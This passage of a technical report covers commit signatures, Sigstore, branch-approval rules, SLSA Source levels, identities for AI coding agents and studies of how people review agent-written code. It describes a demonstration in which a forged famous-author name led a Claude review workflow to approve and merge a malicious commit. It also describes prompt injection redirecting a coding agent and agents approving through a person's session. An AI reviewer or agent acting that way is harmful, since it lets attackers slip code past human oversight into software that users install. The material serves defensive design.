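The argument for using a person's key is that a person should answer for the change, as the kernel's maintainers insist. A project can use both an agent's key and a person's key. The agent signs its commit, then Dana reviews it, merges it on the laptop and signs the merge. The first signature identifies the agent's key, and the second links Dana's key to the decision to accept the change. The second signature is weak evidence of Dana's approval if the agent can make it too, so Dana's key must require a touch or a passphrase each time.

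### Revoked keys and dates

Developers revoke a key when they suspect someone has copied it, and many replace their keys periodically as a precaution. If platforms rechecked every old commit against the current keys, years of legitimate commits could lose their "Verified" mark. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) describes how GitHub avoids this by checking the signature once, when the commit arrives, and storing a permanent record of the result.

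The record also applies to a thief's commits. If someone steals Dana's key and uploads a signed commit on Monday, GitHub still shows that commit as "Verified" after Dana revokes the key on Tuesday.

Dana then has to work out which commits came from the thief. The dates inside the commits don't help, because they come from the signer's computer and a thief can set them to any value before signing. GitHub's record is more useful because it includes the time GitHub checked the signature, which the thief cannot choose. Anyone can see this time by hovering over the mark. For commits made before GitHub began keeping these records, the time may be much later than the upload, because GitHub creates the record the next time it verifies the signature.

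Checking a signature locally can give a different result. Once a PGP key's revocation is in the local keyring, gpg warns about every signature from that key, including those the owner made long before the key was stolen.

### From SHA-1 to SHA-256

A signature covers files only through their hashes, so it is no stronger than the hash function. Git has traditionally used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash.

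To exploit a collision, an attacker would prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, persuade Dana to sign a commit containing the harmless one, and later give users the malicious one. Dana's signature would be valid with either file, however strong Dana's key was. Replacing a file that Dana wrote is far harder, because the attacker has to match a hash they did not choose, and nobody has publicly shown how to do that with SHA-1. Git also detects files built with the known collision techniques.

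Git's developers chose SHA-256 to replace SHA-1 in 2018. Git's *Hash function transition* describes a plan that lets each repository switch without waiting for others and makes new signatures rely on the stronger hash. A commit's `tree` and `parent` lines contain hashes, which have 64 characters with SHA-256 instead of 40, so the same commit has different text and needs a different signature.

The plan lets developers sign the SHA-1 text, the SHA-256 text or both (quoted on Git's mailing list in dwh, 2021, *Preserving the ability to have both SHA1 and SHA256 signatures*). A later change put SHA-256 signatures in a separate header, `gpgsig-sha256`, so that software can identify which text each signature covers (carlson, 2020, *commit*). Converting a project does not strengthen its old signatures. To check one, Git has to reconstruct the SHA-1 text that the developer originally signed.

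### Old 1024-bit keys

Many PGP keys use RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the private key. Some developers still have 1024-bit RSA keys, a length that was once common. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results by AI agents, working with human cryptographers, that make such keys cheaper to attack. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

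Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a way to forge a signature without finding the private key. The attacker must first get the signing device to sign about four billion values of the attacker's choosing. Each forgery then takes the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, down from 1,380 in an experiment two months earlier. Factoring the same key would take at least 500,000 core-years. AI agents demonstrated the forgery in 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, using a software imitation of a signing device.

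This attack is poorly suited to commits. It needs four billion signatures, far more than a developer's laptop would make, and it does not apply to devices that hash the message themselves. It also works best when the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes that the device signs, but a SHA-256 hash supplies only 32. DeepMind estimates that its method for 32 bytes is 1,600 times better than the previous one, but nobody has run it at a realistic size. An attacker with that much access to Dana's key could also just use it to sign a malicious commit.

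The other result matters more for old keys because it requires only public keys, which anyone can download from key servers and hosting platforms. An attacker can do one large computation that helps factor many keys of the same length. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), each additional 1024-bit key then takes about one-thirtieth of the computation needed by earlier methods for attacking many keys at once. The figure comes from a mathematical model, and Antipov notes that the shared computation alone takes about as much work as breaking one key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes the largest comparable success so far, an 896-bit number that Stephen Weis factored in September with Claude's help, in ten days and using about 30 GPU-years.

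More weaknesses may be found. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models have found flaws in some of the mathematical problems behind current encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving up the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

Developers who still have a 1024-bit key should revoke it and remove it from their accounts. Otherwise, someone who eventually factors it could sign a new commit, date it 2012 and pass it off as old to anyone who still trusts the key. Genuine signatures from that key would also lose most of their value as evidence, unless a separate record, such as GitHub's record of when it checked them, shows that they existed before anyone could have broken the key.

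## Sigstore: short-lived certificates and a public log

Anyone who signs with a long-lived key has to protect it for years. Dana could lose the key with an old laptop, or a thief could copy it and sign malicious releases for months before anyone noticed. The library's users have to find Dana's real public key and check whether Dana has revoked it. If they skip these steps, the signature doesn't protect them. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), most teams faced with this burden don't sign.

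Sigstore, a free public service, replaces the long-lived signing key with a temporary one and a login the developer already has. Sigstore's developers call this "keyless" signing, although each signature still uses a key.

### One keyless signature

Suppose that Dana signs the upload library's release file at 10:00 with Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program. Sigstore's *Security model* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* describe what happens:

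1. Dana logs in to Google, GitHub or Microsoft in a browser. The provider issues an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement that this is dana@example.org.
2. Cosign generates a private key and a matching public key in memory.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the public key to Dana's address, and publishes the certificate in a public log.
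4. Cosign signs the file with the private key.
5. Cosign uploads the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log.
6. Cosign discards the private key.

The certificate expires after 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Cosign never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore. A CI workflow follows the same steps, except that the platform running it supplies the token and nobody has to log in.

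### Checking an expired certificate

Two years later, a website's developer downloads the file. The developer first has to specify whose signature to expect, here dana@example.org with Google as the identity provider. Cosign then checks that:

- Fulcio issued the certificate to that identity and published it
- the signature matches both the file and the public key in the certificate
- a trusted timestamp puts the signature within the certificate's 10 minutes
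- Rekor's log contains an entry for this signature.

The certificate expired long ago, but it only needed to be valid when Dana signed. If a thief had copied the private key from the memory of Dana's computer and used it at 10:30, the signature would match, but the timestamp would be after the certificate expired. Rekor originally supplied this timestamp, but in Rekor v2, released in October 2025, a separate timestamp service supplies it, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*.

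The checks protect users only if they all apply to the same file. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a flaw in Cosign before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. An attacker could attach an unrelated log entry to a file, and Cosign would still accept the file.

When all the checks pass, the developer knows that someone who could log in as Dana signed this exact file at about 10:00. The file may still contain the path traversal vulnerability, as it could with an ordinary commit signature.

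### The log as a hash tree

Rekor has to convince users that an entry is in the log without making them download the log. It does this with a Merkle tree, in which each entry has a hash, each pair of hashes has a combined hash, and so on up to a single hash called the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
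        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Rekor signs the root. Suppose that Dana's signature is entry 3. To prove that it is in the log, Rekor supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier then does the following:

1. Hash Dana's entry to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
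3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed root.

To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find different data that gives the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

The proof needs one hash for each level below the root. Doubling the number of entries adds one level, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For about a billion entries (2³⁰), that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. Sending the hash of every entry would take about 34 gigabytes.

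Rekor v2 returns the proof when Cosign uploads the signature, and Sigstore recommends storing it alongside the file. Users can then check the proof without contacting the log.

An inclusion proof does not show that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show users a tree that contains a forged signature and show Dana one that does not. To catch this, independent monitors compare the roots they receive and check that each new tree contains all the old entries. In November 2025, Sigstore also enabled "witnessing" in Rekor v2, where outside parties called witnesses sign a root only after checking that new entries were added without changing earlier ones.

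### Watching the log

If a thief takes over Dana's Google account and signs a malicious release, every check passes. But users' software rejects signatures that are not in the log, so the thief has to leave a public record under Dana's name. Dana can discover the theft by searching the log for unfamiliar signatures. Sigstore does not do this for its users, so the log helps only if someone checks it.

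Monitoring the log has been hard. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how the team behind AICR, an NVIDIA software project, tried to detect unexpected signatures under its release workflow's identity. Rekor v1's search index could not look up that kind of identity, so the team had to read every entry, and its scanner read entries about 50 times slower than the log added them. Rekor v2 serves entries in batches of 256, which made scanning about 100 times faster, enough for one program to keep up.

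Sigstore had planned to make v2 the default but has since decided to keep v1 for the foreseeable future. Both v2 and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures require changes to users' software, and the developers want to limit the disruption. Projects can choose v2 themselves, as NVIDIA did. Those that sign from a workflow and stay on v1 have the monitoring problem that NVIDIA found. In early 2026, Sigstore (2026) reported that work had begun on a website for monitoring the log, with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

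### Signing commits with gitsign

Gitsign applies the same method to commits. Git passes the commit's text to gitsign instead of gpg, a browser window opens for Dana to log in, and Git stores the resulting signature and certificate in the commit. Git's usual verification command then shows Dana's email address and the log entry number, as Sigstore's *Gitsign* demonstrates.

GitHub marks commits signed with gitsign as "Unverified" because it does not trust Fulcio as a certificate authority, so a project that uses gitsign needs its own check. Chainguard, a software security company, offers a tool that checks every commit in a pull request against a list of authorised signers.

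A gitsign certificate can also name a workflow. Buildkite, a CI provider, explains how to sign commits with the identity of a particular pipeline. To verify such a commit, the user specifies the expected pipeline and token issuer. The issuer matters because a different identity provider could issue a token for the same name.

A certificate with Dana's address links the commit to a login that Dana should control, while a workflow's certificate links it to an automated job. Anyone who can start or edit that job may be able to obtain a signature. PyPI, the Python package registry, warns that keyless signing does not replace limits on who can trigger a workflow.

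### Which identity a coding agent should hold

Unsigned author names can already mislead AI reviewers. *Co-authored-by is a Lie* (Duffy, 2026) describes an April 2026 demonstration in which Manifold Security researchers put a famous developer's name on a malicious commit. A review workflow running Claude treated the author as an industry legend, then approved and merged the commit. Requiring a valid signature from that developer would have stopped this forgery, but a project must first decide whose signature to require for an agent's commits.

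The model's name is a poor choice of identity, because many copies of a model run at the same time for different people. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that anyone with access to an agent's software or API key can copy it, and nothing distinguishes the copies. Most standards groups therefore treat an agent as a workload, a running program that gets short-lived credentials from the system it runs on. The payments company Block uses this approach in production. Another group cited in the survey wants every such identity to have a named owner.

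Sigstore suits a coding agent that runs in a CI workflow, because the agent can use the workflow's token to sign with gitsign and there is no stored key for an attacker to steal. The certificate would identify the job but, like Copilot's signature, would not identify who directed the agent. An agent on Dana's laptop has no separate login by default, so if Dana completes the browser login for it, the certificate names Dana.

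Duffy gives each agent on a personal system its own hardware-protected SSH key. Each commit also includes a session number that links it to the agent's task. The hardware makes the keys hard to copy, but another program on the same computer might still be able to request a signature. *git-sign* (Ecosyste.ms, 2026), a small tool, instead re-signs an agent's commits with a person's key. This satisfies a rule requiring signed commits but hides which commits the agent made.

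Other researchers want agents to have more independent identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that each agent hold a key under a decentralized identifier, a name that does not depend on one central provider. The keys would then need protecting again, and someone could also trick an agent into misusing its own. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes keeping the key in a separate device that accepts requests only from registered agents. Each session would include an expiry time, a quota and the exact wording of the user's request. If the device kept those records, an investigator could compare a signed commit with what the user had asked for.

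In *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison (2026) argues that AI models should have no keys. People and organisations would sign with their own keys, bots would have keys with limited authority, and a model would appear only in a `Drafted-With` trailer. Morrison accepts that this trailer does not prove which tools the author used. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there.

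Morrison's signature covers only the commit's `tree` hash, which is meant to let it survive rebasing and squashing. But the tree includes every file in the project, so if the main branch has changed since Dana started work, rebasing usually produces a different tree and the signature fails. The signature also doesn't cover the commit message, so someone could change the `Drafted-With` trailer without invalidating the signature.

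For the upload library, the most practical choice would be to give the agent a workflow identity and have Dana keep signing the merge. Existing tools support both.

### Whom users have to trust

With keyless signing, Dana doesn't have to look after a key, but users have to trust several services instead. The table summarises Sigstore's own analysis of what an attacker could do by taking over each part.

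| The attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's login account | Sign anything that users trust Dana to sign | Dana, by watching the log |
| The identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Those users, by watching the log |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name | The people named, by watching the certificate log |
| Rekor v1 | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a real one exists | Monitors that compare copies of the log |
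| Sigstore's root keys | Replace all of Sigstore's services | Possibly monitors, but Sigstore could not recover by itself |

Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account used to sign, but it has no way to check through OIDC whether an account uses it. The root keys have stronger protection. They are held by five people from different companies and universities, and users' software relies on these keys to determine which Fulcio and Rekor keys to trust. If someone steals a Fulcio or Rekor key, the root keyholders can revoke it from a stated time, so that earlier signatures remain valid.

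### The privacy cost

The log can expose a theft because anyone can read it and nobody can delete an entry. Dana's email address and the time of each signature are therefore permanently public. In August 2025, OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* introduced a searchable copy of the log, which helps researchers but makes it easier to collect one person's signing history.

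Public commits already contain an email address, but Dana can set that to anything in Git, while the certificate contains the address supplied by the identity provider. Signing from a private project can also reveal the names of its repository and workflow, although the log stores the signed file only as a hash. A company can avoid this by running its own copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't monitor the log.

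### The case for keys that authors hold

Morrison objects to gitsign mainly because the identity belongs to the login provider. If Dana moves from Google to Microsoft, her new signatures have a different identity, and if Google closes the account, Dana can no longer sign under the old one. Morrison would have developers publish their public keys in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. This removes the login provider, but users must then trust whoever controls the domain and its records.

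*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that publishers sign packages with their own keys and that users' software remember those keys. The registry would add a second signature to show that it distributed the package, a fact Sigstore does not record. But McCann's security analysis assumes that attackers cannot obtain a publisher's private key, and key theft is one of the main problems Sigstore is meant to solve.

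Critics also complain that Sigstore has no way to revoke a developer's certificate. Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* replies that quick expiry serves the same purpose, and that the log lets users reject individual signatures. Chainguard has a commercial interest in Sigstore, but its argument is sound when a signing key is stolen. It is weaker when a login is stolen, because the thief can keep getting new certificates until Dana recovers the account.

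OpenPubkey, a related project, also uses logins and temporary keys but needs less infrastructure, though it still relies on the identity provider. Docker used OpenPubkey to sign the official images on Docker Hub, its public store of packaged software, according to *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024).

Developers can also keep their own key and use the public log. NVIDIA's AICR supports this, with a public key in the log entry instead of a Fulcio certificate. Dana would have to protect the key again, but could sign without depending on Google. If users rejected signatures that were missing from the log, a thief who copied the key would have to leave a record that Dana could find.

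## Rules that require a second person to approve a change

Dana can make every signature described so far without anyone else's help. A project that wants a second person's agreement has to block changes that nobody else has approved, and most projects leave this to their hosting platform.

### How a platform enforces approval

An administrator marks the main branch as protected and chooses rules for it. When someone tries to merge a pull request or push commits directly, the platform checks the rules and accepts or refuses the change. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a basic approval rule, which sets how many people with write access must approve. A project has to choose the approval rule explicitly, because GitHub also offers a rule that requires a pull request but no approval.

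On GitHub, a reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is away, anyone with write access can dismiss the review, unless the project limits dismissal to chosen people. GitHub added this restriction to rulesets, its newer system of branch rules, in July 2026 (GitHub, *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

Someone with write access may not know the code being changed, so a project can list "code owners" for particular files and require approval from any one of a file's owners. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter rule that can, for example, require two approvals from the security team for any change to login code. The upload library's maintainers could use this rule to send every change in `save_upload` to someone who knows about path traversal.

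An approval can also go out of date. Suppose Kim, another maintainer, approves Dana's pull request on Monday and the agent pushes another commit on Tuesday. GitHub still counts Kim's approval unless the project has turned on the option to dismiss stale approvals. With that option on, GitHub stores the set of changes Kim approved and cancels the approval if that set changes. GitHub recommends this option to projects worried about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved code after the approval. A weaker option requires an approval from someone other than the last person to push, so that reviewers don't have to restart a long review.

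GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, removes approvals by default when the changes differ from those approved. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, it compares a fingerprint of the changes, so an approval can remain in place after a rebase that doesn't alter them.

The default settings are surprisingly permissive about who can bypass these rules. *About protected branches* explains that GitHub's older branch protection rules do not apply to administrators unless the project selects an extra setting. GitHub's newer rulesets have a list of roles, teams and apps that may bypass them. On GitLab, users can by default change the approval rules for an individual merge request, even if they wrote it.

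An attacker who takes over an administrator's account gets these powers too. In June 2018, someone used a leaked password to take over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, and pushed commits containing commands to delete files. The malicious commits stayed on the main branches for eight to ten hours, according to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026). Branch protection could not have helped much, because the stolen account had permission to change it.

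### The four levels of the SLSA Source track

People who install the upload library cannot see how its maintainers have set these rules. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source track, which grades how a project controls changes to its code and requires the platform to issue evidence that users can check.

| Level | What it requires | Evidence for each commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system such as Git | A summary that states the level |
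| 2 | The platform preserves the branch's history and prevents anyone from rewriting it | Also source provenance: who changed the branch, when, and which controls applied |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own documented rules on chosen branches and tags | Provenance that covers those rules |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch | Provenance that covers the review as well |

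Source provenance is the platform's detailed record of how a commit reached a branch. It might include the test results, how the contributors logged in and who reviewed the change. The platform must create the record when the branch changes, since one written months later would be easier to fake. SLSA leaves the format to each platform.

Few users would want to interpret every platform's format, so an authority with access to the provenance condenses it into a verification summary attestation. Shortened, one for the upload library might contain:

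```
subject:             <hash of the merged commit>
sourceRefs:          refs/heads/main
resourceUri:         <address of the library's repository>
verifier:            <service that checked the provenance>
timeVerified:        2026-12-01T11:00:00Z
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3
```

A project can add its own claims to the last field, for instance that every change passed its tests. The names of these claims begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The specification's list of levels for this field stops at 3, although the track has four levels.

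### A rule switched off for one commit

An administrator can turn off required approval, push a commit and turn the rule back on within a minute. Git keeps no trace of this, and the only record is in the platform's own audit log. Suppose that the upload library's main branch goes through five commits:

```
A   before the approval rule existed
B   rule on      (continuity starts)
C   rule on
D   rule off
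E   rule on      (continuity starts again)
```

Kim properly reviewed the change that produced E. But every commit is a snapshot of the whole project, so E also contains whatever the administrator added in D, which a check of E's review alone would miss.

SLSA deals with this by requiring continuity. Each control has a start commit, which is reset if any commit enters the branch while the control is off. The project can claim required approval from B to C and again from E, but not continuously since B.

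E can return to Level 4 while still containing D's unreviewed code, because SLSA's claims do not cover commits before the new start. The summary does not have to include the start date, so a careful user currently has to look for the gap in the source provenance. SLSA lists the length of continuity as a possible future addition.

### Whether an agent can be a trusted robot

At Level 4, either one trusted person must upload a change and another review it, or two trusted persons must review a change that somebody else uploaded. Both must agree to the final version, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. A trusted person is a human whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one of the two trusted persons.

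Under SLSA, trusted robots may skip two-party review. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, and that the robot works in explicitly defined contexts.

A coding agent that reads strangers' issues should not qualify as a trusted robot. That definition might admit it if read literally, since a bug report changes neither the agent's account nor its program. But the definition is useful only if controlling the program means controlling what the robot does. That is roughly true of Dependabot, but prompt injection lets a stranger redirect a coding agent without touching its code, as the Cline attacker did. If such an agent had a trusted robot's exemption, the stranger's change could reach the main branch without human review.

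Preventing strangers from directing the agent does not fully solve the problem, because any one person with write access can still direct it alone. An agent that accepts any task also has no explicitly defined context. A narrower agent, such as one that only updates translations, might qualify if two people had to approve every change to its prompt and settings and it read only text that had already passed review.

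By default, GitHub treats the Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor and does not run CI workflows on its changes until a person allows the workflows to run, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Administrators can turn this requirement off to get test results sooner.

### Whether prompting and approving makes two parties

Suppose Dana asks Copilot to fix a crash, then reads and approves the resulting pull request. This is arguably two-party review, because one party wrote the code and another checked it. Dana may well spot a mistake that the agent missed.

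That argument works for accidents but not for abuse. Level 4 is meant to prevent anyone from changing the software alone, but Dana could ask the agent for a back door and then approve it. Only one trusted person has agreed to the change, so Dana and the agent count as one party.

If Kim also approves the change, whether it meets the two-person requirement depends on who counts as the uploader. Dana and Kim are enough if Dana is the uploader. If Copilot is, SLSA requires two human reviewers, so Dana, who requested the change, must also review the final version. Treating Copilot as the uploader is safer because people who write code by hand usually know what is in it, whereas someone who wrote a one-line prompt may never have looked at the result. GitLab's feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* proposes rules that could require two human approvals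 for code from AI accounts while keeping one for code that people wrote.

### GitHub's and GitLab's rules for the requester

Both platforms try to stop Dana from being the only approver. GitHub names Copilot as the pull request's author and does not count Dana's approval. If the project requires one approval, Kim's is necessary and sufficient, even if Dana never reads the finished code. If the project requires no approvals, the rule has no effect.

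GitLab names Dana as the author instead. Its agents use a "composite identity", an access token that links the agent's service account to the person who started the task. The agent can access only what both the service account and that person can access. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that, for compliance purposes, GitLab treats prompting an AI to write code as writing it yourself, and cites security and financial standards that typically forbid people from approving their own changes. Since GitLab by default prevents authors from approving their own merge requests, Dana cannot approve this one.

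According to GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for developers of the platform, when the agent pushes commits directly, the agent is the Git author of those commits in the merge request and Dana is the committer. A project can also bar committers from approving, which excludes Dana as well, but this setting is off by default. GitLab warns that if someone else rebases the branch, that person becomes the committer, and the earlier committer may be able to approve.

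Neither safeguard identifies a human when an agent runs on a schedule. The service account is then both author and committer, so GitLab has no requester to exclude, and the person who wrote the scheduled prompt could apparently approve the agent's work. A project that uses scheduled agents should require a reviewer who cannot edit those automations.

### AI reviews that count as approvals

An AI system can also be the reviewer. Since 1 September 2026, a review by Copilot can count toward GitHub's required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval as it would a person's.

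A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. The announcement about approvals lists no exception for that agent's work. If none applies, a project that requires one approval and turns on both features could merge code that Copilot both wrote and approved. That merge would not meet SLSA's Level 4, which requires two humans.

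In a beta feature, GitLab's AI reviewer, Duo, can approve a merge request, but its approval does not count toward the required number. If a project lets human objections block a merge, Duo's objections can block it too, until Duo approves a later version or a user overrides it, according to GitLab's *Code Review Flow*. This asymmetry is sensible because a mistaken approval can let a vulnerability through, which is worse than the delay caused by a mistaken objection. GitLab may not keep it, since its *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting organisations decide whether Duo's approval counts, and suggests that regulated ones use it only for advice.

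Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, argues that evidence should count only for the properties its source can establish. By that standard, an AI review may support a claim that the code has no obvious bugs, but it cannot show that a second, independent person in the organisation agreed to the change.

### Checking the rules without trusting the platform

So far, the platform has enforced the rules and also supplied the evidence that it did so. Gittuf, a tool that adds a security layer to Git, stores the rules and a signed record of changes in the repository itself. Anyone with a copy can then check them. For the upload patch, it would work like this:

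1. The maintainers sign a policy, for example that changes to the main branch need the agreement of two of three listed keys.
2. Kim approves the patch and signs an attestation of that approval.
3. Dana merges the patch and signs a new log entry, which contains the branch's name, the new commit's hash and the previous entry's hash.
4. A user who copies the repository goes through the log from the start and checks each entry, with its approvals, against the policy in force at the time.
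5. The user checks that the main branch points to the commit in the last entry.

If an administrator turned off GitHub's approval rule to push commit D, GitHub would accept the commit, but the user's check would fail because the second key's approval was missing. Someone who took over GitHub's server could not add that approval without the second key.

The log also covers tags, which many projects use to mark releases. In March 2025, an attacker with a leaked access token moved almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to one malicious commit. About 23,000 repositories used this component in their CI workflows. With gittuf, each move would have needed a signature from a key that the policy allowed to move tags.

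Users still have to get the first set of trusted keys from a reliable source. Gittuf also counts keys rather than people, so if the policy lists both Dana's key and the agent's, and both are on Dana's laptop, Dana can satisfy a two-key rule alone.

Day-to-day use is awkward too. When Dana clicks GitHub's merge button, GitHub moves the branch but holds no key that the policy recognises. The project offers a GitHub app that turns approvals on the website into signed attestations, but the app does not solve the merge problem, and it relies on GitHub to confirm that Kim clicked "approve". The software is also young. Debian's *GITTUF(1)* lists packaged versions from 0.9 to 0.13.

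### Attention, competence and collusion

Kim's approval, even as a signed attestation, shows only that Kim's account or key was used to approve a particular version. It doesn't show how much of the change Kim read. GitLab can make approvers log in again for each approval, which makes it harder for an agent using Kim's open session to approve on Kim's behalf, but Kim can still enter a password without opening the patch.

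Platforms check an approver's permissions but not their knowledge of the code. Kim might have write access because of years spent on the library's documentation, and might read the upload patch carefully without realising that the deleted lines kept files inside the folder. Code-owner rules make such a mistake less likely if the project chose its owners for their expertise.

A two-person rule does not stop two people who agree to insert a back door, or one person who has persuaded the project to authorise a second account under another name. Requiring approvals from different teams makes both schemes harder, but a small library with two maintainers has no second team.

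## How people review machine-written changes

Researchers have studied how carefully people read a change before approving it. They have counted reviewers' recorded actions on pull requests and given developers code with known flaws to review.

### Who comments on an agent's pull request

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the comments on 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the public collection that the data come from. The collection covers 2,807 popular GitHub projects up to 1 August 2025, before most of the growth in agent use.

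| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in 15.9% of the pull requests. In the other 84%, either nobody commented or only agents did. Mixed reviews made up 31.09% of the pull requests that had any review (4,034 of 12,975). The paper's text misprints this share as 40.34%, which looks like the count with a decimal point added.

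These figures do not measure how many changes people read. A maintainer who studies a patch, finds nothing wrong and merges it without commenting leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. Duma and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, so they classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed. They probably also missed many approvals given without a comment. Their total of 39,122 comments matches the number of discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 review verdicts, such as "approve", in a separate table.

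The data are also skewed toward one project, which supplied 8,913 of the pull requests (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*). But leaving that project out would raise the human share to only about 22%, even if people commented on none of its pull requests.

The low figure may have little to do with AI. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The kind of participation differed, though. All the comments came from people on 25% of the reviewed human pull requests, compared with 8% of the agents'. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work. Someone who writes such an instruction is following the result but may not have read the code. Many of the remaining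 comments evaluate the change, and some just say "thanks" or "LGTM" (looks good to me).

### What maintainers accept

Merge decisions are also evidence of how people review machine-written changes. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it, in the same 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. They merged 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests without revision, compared with 58.5% of the other accepted ones.

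The same people submitted both sets, so a contributor's reputation cannot explain the gap. Maintainers mostly rejected the agent's work for reasons specific to the project, such as an alternative solution or a change that was too large. When developers revised an agent's pull request before it was merged, 47.7% of the revisions included bug fixes. The sample contains only pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code", and developers who disclose that they used an agent may also be more likely to check their work.

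Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 agent pull requests in the AIDev data that were meant to improve security, such as by fixing a vulnerability or adding a login check. Among closed pull requests, maintainers merged 61.5% of these, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The security pull requests also drew more comments, with an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0 for the others.

Most of the difference in merge rates comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues split the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions:

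| Length of description | Security, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Security pull requests fared clearly worse than others only in the group with the longest descriptions, which contained three-quarters of the security pull requests. Description length is a crude measure of a change's size, since an agent can write 400 words about a two-line fix.

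Siddiq and colleagues also found that maintainers merged 79.2% of 634 human-written security pull requests from the same projects, compared with 61.5% of the agents'. They attribute this difference to heightened scrutiny of agents, but they didn't adjust for size, which had explained most of the other gap.

The time each pull request stayed open also fits poorly with that explanation. The median security pull request closed in 3.9 hours for agents and 7 hours for people. For other work, the medians were under 7 minutes for agents and 4.4 hours for people. Few reviewers can understand a substantial change in 7 minutes. Some developers will have read the code in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request, but in those cases only the author checked it.

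### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Merge records show what reviewers decided, but not what they missed. To measure that, researchers need code whose flaws they already know.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change. The change let users register for a website and contained two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hash function so fast that attackers can guess passwords in bulk. The researchers told everyone that the code compiled and passed its tests, and randomly varied the rest of the instructions.

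| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Review it for security with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Review it for security with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

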